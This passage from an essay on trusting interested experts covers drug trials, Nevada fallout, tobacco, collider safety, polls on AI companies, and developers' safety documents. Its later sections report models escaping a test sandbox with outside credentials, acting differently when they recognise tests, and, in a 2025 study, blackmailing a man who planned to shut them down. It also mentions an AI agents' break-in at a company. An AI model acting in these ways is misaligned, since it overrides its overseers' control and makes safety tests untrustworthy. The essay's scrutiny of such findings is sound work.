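Sponsors also pay for much sound research that might not otherwise happen. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage trial funded by industry, and an average of about £1.3 million for trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. Manufacturers also know their products best, and may drop the weak ones before an expensive trial. Honest testing would then give them more good results than other people get. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone, and in 80 per cent of those industry funded with others. Dropping weak products early could explain some of that difference, and so could bias.

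Comparing trials of the same treatment avoids part of this problem. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, reviewed eight studies that did so, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, they found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the benefit, but trials in which the funder was likely to have influenced the work exaggerated the benefit by about 12 per cent on average. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link in heart trials, but industry had funded 88 per cent of these, which left few independent trials for comparison. Preliminary figures from the largest study of this kind, presented at the Peer Review Congress, suggest that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit by 10 per cent.

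So it seems to matter more whether the sponsor controls the work than whether it pays for it, although Nejstgaard and colleagues want others to confirm their result. Sponsors often do control the work. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) looked at 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academics had entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor. The reply on behalf of sponsors therefore supports giving their studies less weight rather than ignoring them. But people who receive a public reassurance about a danger often have nobody who can check it, whereas somebody outside the company can usually repeat a drug trial.

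### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission ran most of the programme and also told people nearby whether they were safe. Before the first test, it announced in a handbill that health authorities expected no danger outside the test range. In 1957, when many people in the region owned Geiger counters, the commission published a booklet in which it warned readers to expect reports of the counters "going crazy" and advised them not to be bothered.

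The commission knew more than it told them. Its monitors measured the fallout, and after Kodak complained of spoiled film, it gave photographic companies advance notice of where fallout might land, but it gave no such notice to families who drank local milk, which could carry radioactive iodine. The commission's interest was in national defence rather than profit. Its officials thought the tests essential to that defence, and in 1955 one commissioner told the others that nothing must interfere with them. Guerrero's defence of interested experts covers people who care about the good of the country, but here that kind of interest seems to have had much the same effect as a financial one would.

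Hardly anyone outside the government could check its assurances about fallout. People with a Geiger counter could detect fallout but couldn't tell what it would do to a child ten years later. Ranchers who blamed fallout for the deaths of thousands of sheep in 1953 sued the government and lost. In 1982 the judge in that case ruled that government lawyers and witnesses had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned the ruling.

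Statistical evidence took decades to appear. In 1979, *Childhood Leukemias Associated with Fallout from Nuclear Testing*, by Joseph Lyon and colleagues, reported that in the Utah counties with the most fallout, children who grew up during the testing years died of leukaemia 2.4 times as often as those who grew up before or after. The number of deaths was small, and the earlier and later rates were unusually low, so the finding was suggestive rather than conclusive.

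Nearly 1,200 people sued the federal government in *Allen v. United States*. In 1984 the trial judge held that the government had negligently failed to warn people, to measure their exposure properly and to tell them how to reduce it. He found it liable in ten of 24 test cases, and in the others he wasn't satisfied that fallout had caused the cancer. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 1987, not because it found that the warnings had been adequate, but because people can't sue the federal government over policy decisions that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 to people from the affected areas who had developed certain cancers.

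The threat of damages might have kept the commission honest, but that threat turned out not to apply to it. The commission did not ask the people downwind for their consent and only told them not to worry.

### The tobacco companies' promise

The tobacco companies had a different audience, smokers, who could stop buying. In December 1953 news spread that tar from cigarette smoke had caused cancer in mice. On 4 January 1954 most of the large American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious. They also accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration" in their business, and promised to pay for research led by an independent scientist. On Hawley's account of trust, these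 are commitments, so smokers could trust the companies to keep them and feel betrayed when they didn't.

How much the companies knew at the time is less clear than people often assume. A chemist at R. J. Reynolds had surveyed the research in 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer, but some independent scientists still had doubts. By 1958 the companies had much less excuse for denying the link. British tobacco scientists who toured the American industry that year reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, yet the companies went on denying it in public for decades.

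Outsiders could check whether smoking was dangerous, but not what the tobacco companies believed. Anyone with medical records could compare smokers with non-smokers. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had done so in Britain by 1950, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The research programme helped make the danger still seem uncertain, and it could do this with honest scientists. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist who had spent much of his career studying inherited susceptibility to cancer in mice, so he had his own reasons to look for causes other than smoking.

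In the 1990s, leaks and lawsuits made public millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal documents. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the main companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about addiction, "light" cigarettes, and the dangers of smoking and passive smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. By then, people who relied on the Surgeon General instead of the companies had been right for more than 40 years, and they hadn't needed to prove that anyone was lying.

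### Physicists on whether colliders are safe

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. One worry was that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. They knew the subject as well as anyone, but physicists in their field wanted the collider, and one of the four, Wit Busza, led an experiment that would use it. They concluded that there was no danger.

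They had theoretical reasons for this and also an argument from experience. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years with energies like those in the collider, and the Moon is still there. The European laboratory CERN used a similar argument in 2008 for its Large Hadron Collider, which some people thought might create tiny black holes. If it could, cosmic rays would already have made them on Earth, but those would move fast enough to pass straight through, whereas some made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Any black holes that could threaten the Earth would have destroyed such stars long ago, and astronomers still see these stars.

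Both machines then ran for years without harm, but as with a chemical plant, years of safe operation are weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The better reason to think the physicists were right is that they published their full argument, so physicists anywhere, including those with nothing to gain from the colliders, could look for mistakes.

The physicists would also have died in any catastrophe, like plant managers who live on the resident's street, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Adrian Kent's *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) examined a paper by CERN physicists that put the risk at less than one in 50 million and treated that as reassuring. A risk of that size is negligible to a physicist who wants to do the experiment. But for a world of six billion people, one in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory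 could get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent accepted that the theoretical case for safety might be much stronger than this bound. He objected that the physicists had decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable, although being good at physics didn't qualify them to do so.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when experts calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if there is one. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. CERN's case was fairly strong in this respect because it had several separate arguments, but most of the people who checked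 them were also physicists.

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in Hawaii in 2008, and the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without judging the physics. The physicists seem to have given the public good reason to believe them, but the public had no say in whether to take the risk.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide to how often experts deceive

The Nevada and tobacco cases do not show that interested experts usually deceive people, because historians and lawyers study reassurances that turned out to be false and rarely write about, say, a chemical works that was as safe as its owners promised. Suppose that companies and governments give 1,000 reassurances, of which 50 are deceptive. If 40 of the deceptive ones are exposed and become famous, along with five of the honest ones, about nine in ten of the famous cases will be deceptions, even though only one in 20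 of all the reassurances was deceptive.

We can also underestimate how often the public is deceived, because some deceptions never come to light. Fallout and cigarettes caused diseases that statisticians could eventually count, and courts forced the release of documents. A company whose product slightly raised the rate of a common illness might never face such statistics or court orders. Turner and colleagues avoided both errors by starting from a list of every trial that companies had registered, whatever its result. No such list exists for public reassurances, so nobody knows what share of them is honest.

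## Surveys of why people consent and whom they believe

Kongsholm and Kappel's defence of consent based on trust can apply only to people who trust the party asking. Surveys give some idea of how many do. Many volunteers in medical trials seem to consent out of trust, but in polls about artificial intelligence (AI), most Americans say they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What volunteers in medical trials understand

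*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of 135 groups of volunteers. About three quarters of the volunteers understood that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw at any time. Volunteers understand less about how trials work. *The reality of informed consent*, a later review, found that only a small minority of participants clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to. Participants had particular trouble understanding placebos, risks, side effects and randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

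Wadmann (2013), in *Informeret samtykke i kliniske forsøg* ("informed consent in clinical trials"), cites a Spanish survey of 140 volunteers in 40 trials. Of these volunteers, 88 per cent remembered that they could stop, but only 42 per cent knew that the treatment might have side effects, and only 23 per cent knew that chance decided who received it. Of those who remembered getting the written information, 26 per cent said they hadn't read it.

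Better explanations may help, but not reliably. In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, a study of research on diabetes in pregnancy, every participant understood random allocation. But in *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, most patients didn't, and some thought a clinical assessment had decided their group, even though patients had helped design the materials. It also isn't enough to ask people whether they have understood. *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* found that people can rate their understanding of randomisation highly, although many earlier studies had found that trial participants understood it poorly.

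### Why experienced volunteers say yes

Wadmann spent a year doing fieldwork at four Danish hospital clinics during a drug trial for people with both diabetes and heart disease. She interviewed ten of the doctors running trials, eight nurses, seven patients and three drug company representatives, and 56 patients filled in a questionnaire. She was most interested in the quarter of those 56 who were in at least their fourth trial.

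One man said that he hadn't read the information very closely and was happy as long as he got in. A doctor mimicked such patients, who skim the leaflet, agree to the blood tests, ask whether they will get a taxi, and sign. These patients cared about practical matters, such as how many visits the trial required and whether it would hurt. Above all, they wanted to stay with the staff, who had more time for them than ordinary clinics did and often looked after them for years. Patients and staff hugged and exchanged Christmas cards. One patient said that at his old clinic he had been "number 97 or something" and that nobody there had really seen him.

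The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to tell volunteers who is funding a study and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. Wadmann found that these patients regarded funding as a technical matter that wasn't theirs to judge. They evidently weren't asking what the drug company stood to gain, though the finding doesn't show how many could have named the company.

These patients trusted people they knew, and the company benefits from that trust. A nurse who has cared for a man for six years may well deserve his trust, but she didn't design the trial and may know little more than he does about what the company left out of the leaflet.

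Wadmann's findings support Kongsholm and Kappel's observation that people often make serious decisions on trust, but they give less support to the idea that such decisions are voluntary. The patients felt dependent on the health system, and trials had become their way of living with chronic illness. Poverty is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Danish health care is free and Denmark forbids paying people to take part in trials. Wadmann also worries that close relationships make patients less critical of the trials they join and less aware of the risks. She interviewed only seven patients, so her study can't show how common any of this is.

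### Whether Americans trust AI companies

The Danish patients could at least meet the people they relied on, but hardly anyone has met the people who run AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Developers are experts with a stake in the answer, and the public has noticed. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of American adults thought that AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, though 71 per cent also thought they were doing so to advance science and medicine.

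Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in late September how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Three per cent said a lot, 21 per cent some, 29 per cent not so much, and 45 per cent none at all. Eighty-six per cent favoured requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

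The poll followed alarming news, including a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's software agents. This may have lowered trust, but in March 55 per cent of Americans already expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, and in September 53 per cent did. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in October on an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

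### Trust in a product, a company and its statements

Someone might trust a chatbot to summarise a letter, doubt that the company behind it puts safety before profit, and still believe the company when it admits that a model failed a test. Polls often don't distinguish between these kinds of trust. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), for example, doesn't specify what the leaders might be trustworthy about.

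Other polls are more specific. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about AI-generated information, and The Decoder reported the results in *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, includes a question about safety. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, covers how open AI companies are about risk.

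| What Americans judged | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The product: how often they can trust "the information generated by AI" | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| The company: whether they trust developers "to adequately prioritize safety" | Demand Progress, November 2025, 2,257 likely voters | 12% trust, 70% distrust |
| Its statements: whether AI companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products" | Laughlin, May 2026, 1,048 adults | 13% agree |

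Only 33 per cent agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, so at least 54 per cent agreed with neither this statement nor the previous one. Many people have not made up their minds. Morning Consult also asks about individual brands, and 73 per cent of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust the developer Anthropic. A person with no opinion of a company doesn't trust it, so she can't consent on the basis of trust.

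Even the question about being upfront doesn't measure whether people would believe a particular statement. Someone who distrusts a developer could reasonably disbelieve its claim that a model is safe but believe its warning that a model is dangerous, since the warning may go against the developer's interest. A pollster would have to ask about the two kinds of statement separately to find out whether people do this.

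People also trust the same company for some purposes and not others, as O'Neill thinks they should. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's survey of 1,566 registered voters in May, asked which of eight companies they trusted most for various tasks. Google was chosen by 54 per cent for online search but only 10 per cent for developing AI responsibly. That was still the highest share for any company, and 59 per cent chose none or were unsure.

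### Whom people would rather rely on

AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The poll included an argument for deferring to interested experts. Respondents were told that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies should lead on safety standards because they understand the technology best, while others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect everyone. Government-led standards had the support of 62 per cent, and company-led standards 24 per cent. The company option stated that companies would judge their own compliance, which may have put some people off.

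Americans seem to trust AI companies more than the government to use AI responsibly. Laughlin scored each institution by the percentage of respondents who said it can be trusted to do so minus the percentage who said it can't. AI companies scored −14, state and local government −22, and the federal government −28. Universities scored −3 and hospitals −1. Veleonis similarly found that 83 per cent of voters distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, although 58 per cent wanted more federal regulation of it.

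These answers are compatible if people want the companies checked, even by someone they don't trust. Americans may want to rely on rules and penalties because they don't trust anyone involved, much as Baier's shoppers rely on security guards.

Scientists and independent reviewers are more popular. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, asked who should decide how advanced AI is developed, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all came ahead of the companies developing it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Only 9 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly meant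 to protect the public.

Groups that campaign on AI paid for some of these polls, but Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of independent standards, which suggests that the campaigners' wording doesn't explain the result. It is less clear whom the public would accept as independent. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics distrust some safety organisations because they employ developers' former staff and accept free use of the developers' models.

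### Differences between countries

Distrust of AI is much weaker in many other countries. Morning Consult asked people in 28 countries whether they trusted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to do the right thing. Laughlin calculated net trust by subtracting the share who distrusted it from the share who trusted it. Net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. These figures measure trust in a familiar product, so they may be weak evidence of whether people believe what OpenAI tells them about dangers.

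Attitudes to companies also vary widely between countries and industries. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in technology companies was about 30 percentage points lower in the United States than in China, and that the gap was wider for AI companies. Jones links the high trust in China to the country's tight control of information. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

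A developer could therefore argue more plausibly in Nigeria than in Canada that people accept its products on trust. But the same company offers ChatGPT in both countries, so unless it treats Nigerians much better than Canadians, its trustworthiness can't explain the 77-point gap, and many people in one country or the other must be misjudging it.

### Whether using AI shows trust in the company

Most Americans therefore lack the trust in AI companies that Kongsholm and Kappel's argument assumes. A developer could reply that people's behaviour shows they do trust these companies. It is easy to tell a pollster that you distrust AI companies, but people who really distrusted them would presumably stop using their products.

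Use of AI has recently grown without a matching rise in trust, which suggests that use isn't a sign of trust. The Decoder reports that 51 per cent of Americans used AI for research in March 2026, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, while trust in the information it generates barely changed. Only 21 per cent trusted that information most of the time, so at least 30 per cent of adults used AI for research without trusting it that often. Laughlin found that average trust in AI brands fell after October 2025 while chatbot use kept growing.

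Many people who use AI heavily are also wary of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 63 per cent of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 per cent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Heavy users were more optimistic, so the objection has some truth in it. Among them, 29 per cent expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, compared with 9 per cent of non-users.

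People who use a chatbot rely on the company for some things, such as keeping their conversations private. But they can often check the chatbot's summary of a letter against the original, and they can stop using it if it keeps making mistakes. They can do all of this without believing the company when it says its next model won't help anybody build a weapon.

In the Annenberg survey, 21 per cent of adults hadn't used AI in the past month. A developer can't claim that these people accepted the risks of AI by using its products, yet if someone released a dangerous virus with a model's help, they could catch it like anyone else. The 24 per cent of Americans who have at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies could perhaps consent for themselves on the basis of that trust, if it is well placed, but they can't consent for everyone else.

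## What AI developers publish about the risks of their own systems

AI developers publish four main kinds of document about the dangers of their models, and someone who doesn't trust the developers can still read them.

A system card is a developer's account of a new model, usually published when the model is released. It covers tests of the model's abilities, its risks and its safeguards.

In a risk report, a developer assesses several of its models together and argues for a conclusion about how much danger they pose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) used a similar layout, and after each of three main claims Anthropic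 asked whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence.

A safety framework is a set of rules a developer writes for itself, including which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. Twenty companies have since promised to publish one, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published theirs.

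Developers also publish posts about incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, explains how the company changed its containment and monitoring after incidents involving its models.

The developer writes all of these documents and decides what to leave out. Some omissions protect the public, since a full account of a weapons test could help somebody build the weapon. But a developer could use the same freedom to leave out an embarrassing result. Outside testing doesn't fully solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

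Developers also control the standards. Between its previous risk report and the August one, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and its arrangements for reviewing the reports. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such changes, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are writing the standards that others use to grade them.

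### Why a developer's own assessment may be wrong

Developers have a lot to gain from reassuring people. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If it had announced that month that its best models were too dangerous to sell, investors would presumably have paid much less.

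Developers may also not know how dangerous their models are. A model's abilities emerge from training rather than being designed one by one, so the developer has to discover them by testing. Penalties for lying could make a developer more honest, but they wouldn't help it discover dangers it doesn't know about.

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. They want independent auditors to examine confidential material, and they place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would get more work if auditing spread, so they also have a stake in the answer. But readers can test their complaint by checking how much of a system card relies on the word of anyone other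 than the developer.

### The claims in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, opens with a summary of its findings. Here are some of its claims about risk, with the kind of support Anthropic gives for each.

| Claim about Claude Opus 5.5 | Main support |
|---|---|
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development | Anthropic's internal measures, and outside testing |
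| It resists prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better | Anthropic's own tests |
| It gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's own tests |
| It lacks the abilities that would put it over the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic's judgement, drawing on tests |
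| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic's judgement, argued in the August risk report |

Outside support for Anthropic's claim about AI research is weaker than it may appear. Anthropic writes only that external findings were "consistent with" its conclusion, and a test of how well a model does research tasks could be consistent with several views about how fast the whole company is working.

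Readers have to take Anthropic's word for the results of its own tests, but some of the results are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe. For example, when Anthropic tested one of its models on computer tasks without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Developers' judgements about risk are harder to assess, because readers may not know what evidence would have changed them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi gives an example from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic had teams write scientific reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided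 that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The blogger agrees, but wants to know how high the numbers would have to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise. He disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research, because METR, an outside assessor, had just estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

A reader without technical training can compare the wording of successive system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, described the alignment risk of the company's most capable generally available model as "very low". By September the company's overall assessment was "low". Readers can also look for corrections. The list of changes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the company changed a promise about "all future models" above a certain level of ability to one about "all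 future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched its original commitment, which readers can check against the earlier card.

Readers can check who the outside testers were and whether those testers have published anything themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, along with METR and Frontier Design. Readers can also check whether the developer explains why its results mean that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical reading of reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found that the companies usually don't explain this, especially for biological and cyber threats.

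But a layperson can't detect a test that the developer ran but didn't report. Anthropic's claim about prompt injection covers every such evaluation "we report", and outsiders can't tell whether there were others. AI safety tests have no public register like the one that revealed the missing antidepressant trials.

### Anthropic on the weakness of safety tests

Even a developer that reports every test may be using poor tests. Anthropic published advice on designing better evaluations, or "evals", on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

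Anthropic wrote that existing tests are easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that scores can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. Some tests also measure the wrong thing. A model that refused to discuss suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a user who needed help. A model that handles a first message well may also give harmful information by the fifth, after the user has gradually changed the subject.

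According to the card for Opus 5.5, the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Whether it looks safer depends on which of these results the developer puts first.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that this may happen more consistently than its researchers believe. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared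 with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement may come from recognising tests, because Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

### What researchers found in the documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. They divided the promises into 30 indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

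Wang and colleagues' scores measure how much a member of the public could have confirmed from published documents, which was very little on security. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because it may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. The scores also leave out anything published after 2024, when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's own safety framework obliges it to do. They sorted the provisions of the April 2025 version by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. OpenAI gave priority to testing for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues classed these tests as requests and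 found no demands. They also found that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

Part of their argument is that the framework is only a PDF file, an objection that applies to any voluntary policy. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a document published on 18 November 2026, mentioned postponing a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. So a framework can influence a developer without binding it, though the public would have had no guarantee of that delay beforehand.

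The chief executive's power to overrule the safety group was still a concern in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended removing it. For the index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's grades ranged from a B+ for sharing information to a D+ for preparing for the most extreme dangers, an area in which no company scored higher. A developer can therefore be fairly open about a danger without being ready for it.

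The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone who accepted the risks because of the original promises would have reason to reconsider.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on the dangers of AI, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that let others download and adapt their models. The institute says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true, so some grades may be too generous. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but people can check the weakened promises by comparing versions of the frameworks.

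*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company with the median score could almost triple it by adopting all of its peers' best practices, but would still score only 51 per cent.

Most of these documents focus on models that developers sell, but developers also use powerful models to write their own code and train new models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Californian law and the European Union's code of practice both touch on this internal use but don't specify what developers should tell the public. They propose that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. For example,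 a developer would say how long its models work without human direction and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Confidential details would go only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

Such disclosures would still leave room for interpretation. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from an earlier Mythos model, yet Anthropic later denied that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. Both could be true, since faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of development. But the developer chooses which measure counts towards its threshold.

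### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Some critics think AI developers say too much about the dangers of their systems, rather than too little. On this view, a company advertises its product's power when it warns that the product could end the world. Talk of extinction may also distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to adopt rules that only the largest companies can satisfy. Developers' warnings would then be weak evidence of danger, because developers would benefit from making them.

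Critics can point to research that invited alarming headlines. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some models blackmailed him. As Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains, much of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce this result and had closed off the model's other options. The UK AI Security Institute criticised research of this kind for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated readings. The researchers replied that extreme cases help identify real dangers, even if they don't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

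Warnings may also give developers political influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports one of the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints, that Anthropic gave Congress a draft law that would override significant parts of state law on AI. Caution also doesn't always cost a company money. In November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company's shares were up 8 per cent. Share prices can rise for many reasons, but the delay evidently didn't frighten investors.

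Defenders of the companies answer that people with no company to promote are just as worried. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, and over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology he had helped to invent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, is also alarmed. Yann LeCun, the third winner, runs an AI company and is not worried, though we would expect the opposite if warnings were mainly a sales technique.

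The companies' leaders also gave these warnings before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the dangers of superhuman AI in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Sam Altman called such AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he helped to start OpenAI. The warnings can also hurt a company, because saying that its technology might kill everyone makes it easier for opponents to ask why the company is building it. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work at the Center for AI Safety, describe a statement the center organised against Anthropic's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed.

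This reply is convincing against the claim that companies invented the danger to make money, but less convincing as evidence that their leaders are right. People who already believed that AI would be extremely powerful and dangerous had more reason than most to start AI companies, so we should expect the founders to be sincere whether or not they are correct. Holman and Bruner's heart researchers were sincere too. Sincere people can also choose the most dramatic experiment to illustrate their belief, or support the law that suits their company.

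Laypeople can get the general warning from Hinton, Bengio and the academics in the survey, so they don't have to rely on the companies for it. They depend on developers much more for facts about particular models, which outsiders often can't examine.

### Admissions about particular models

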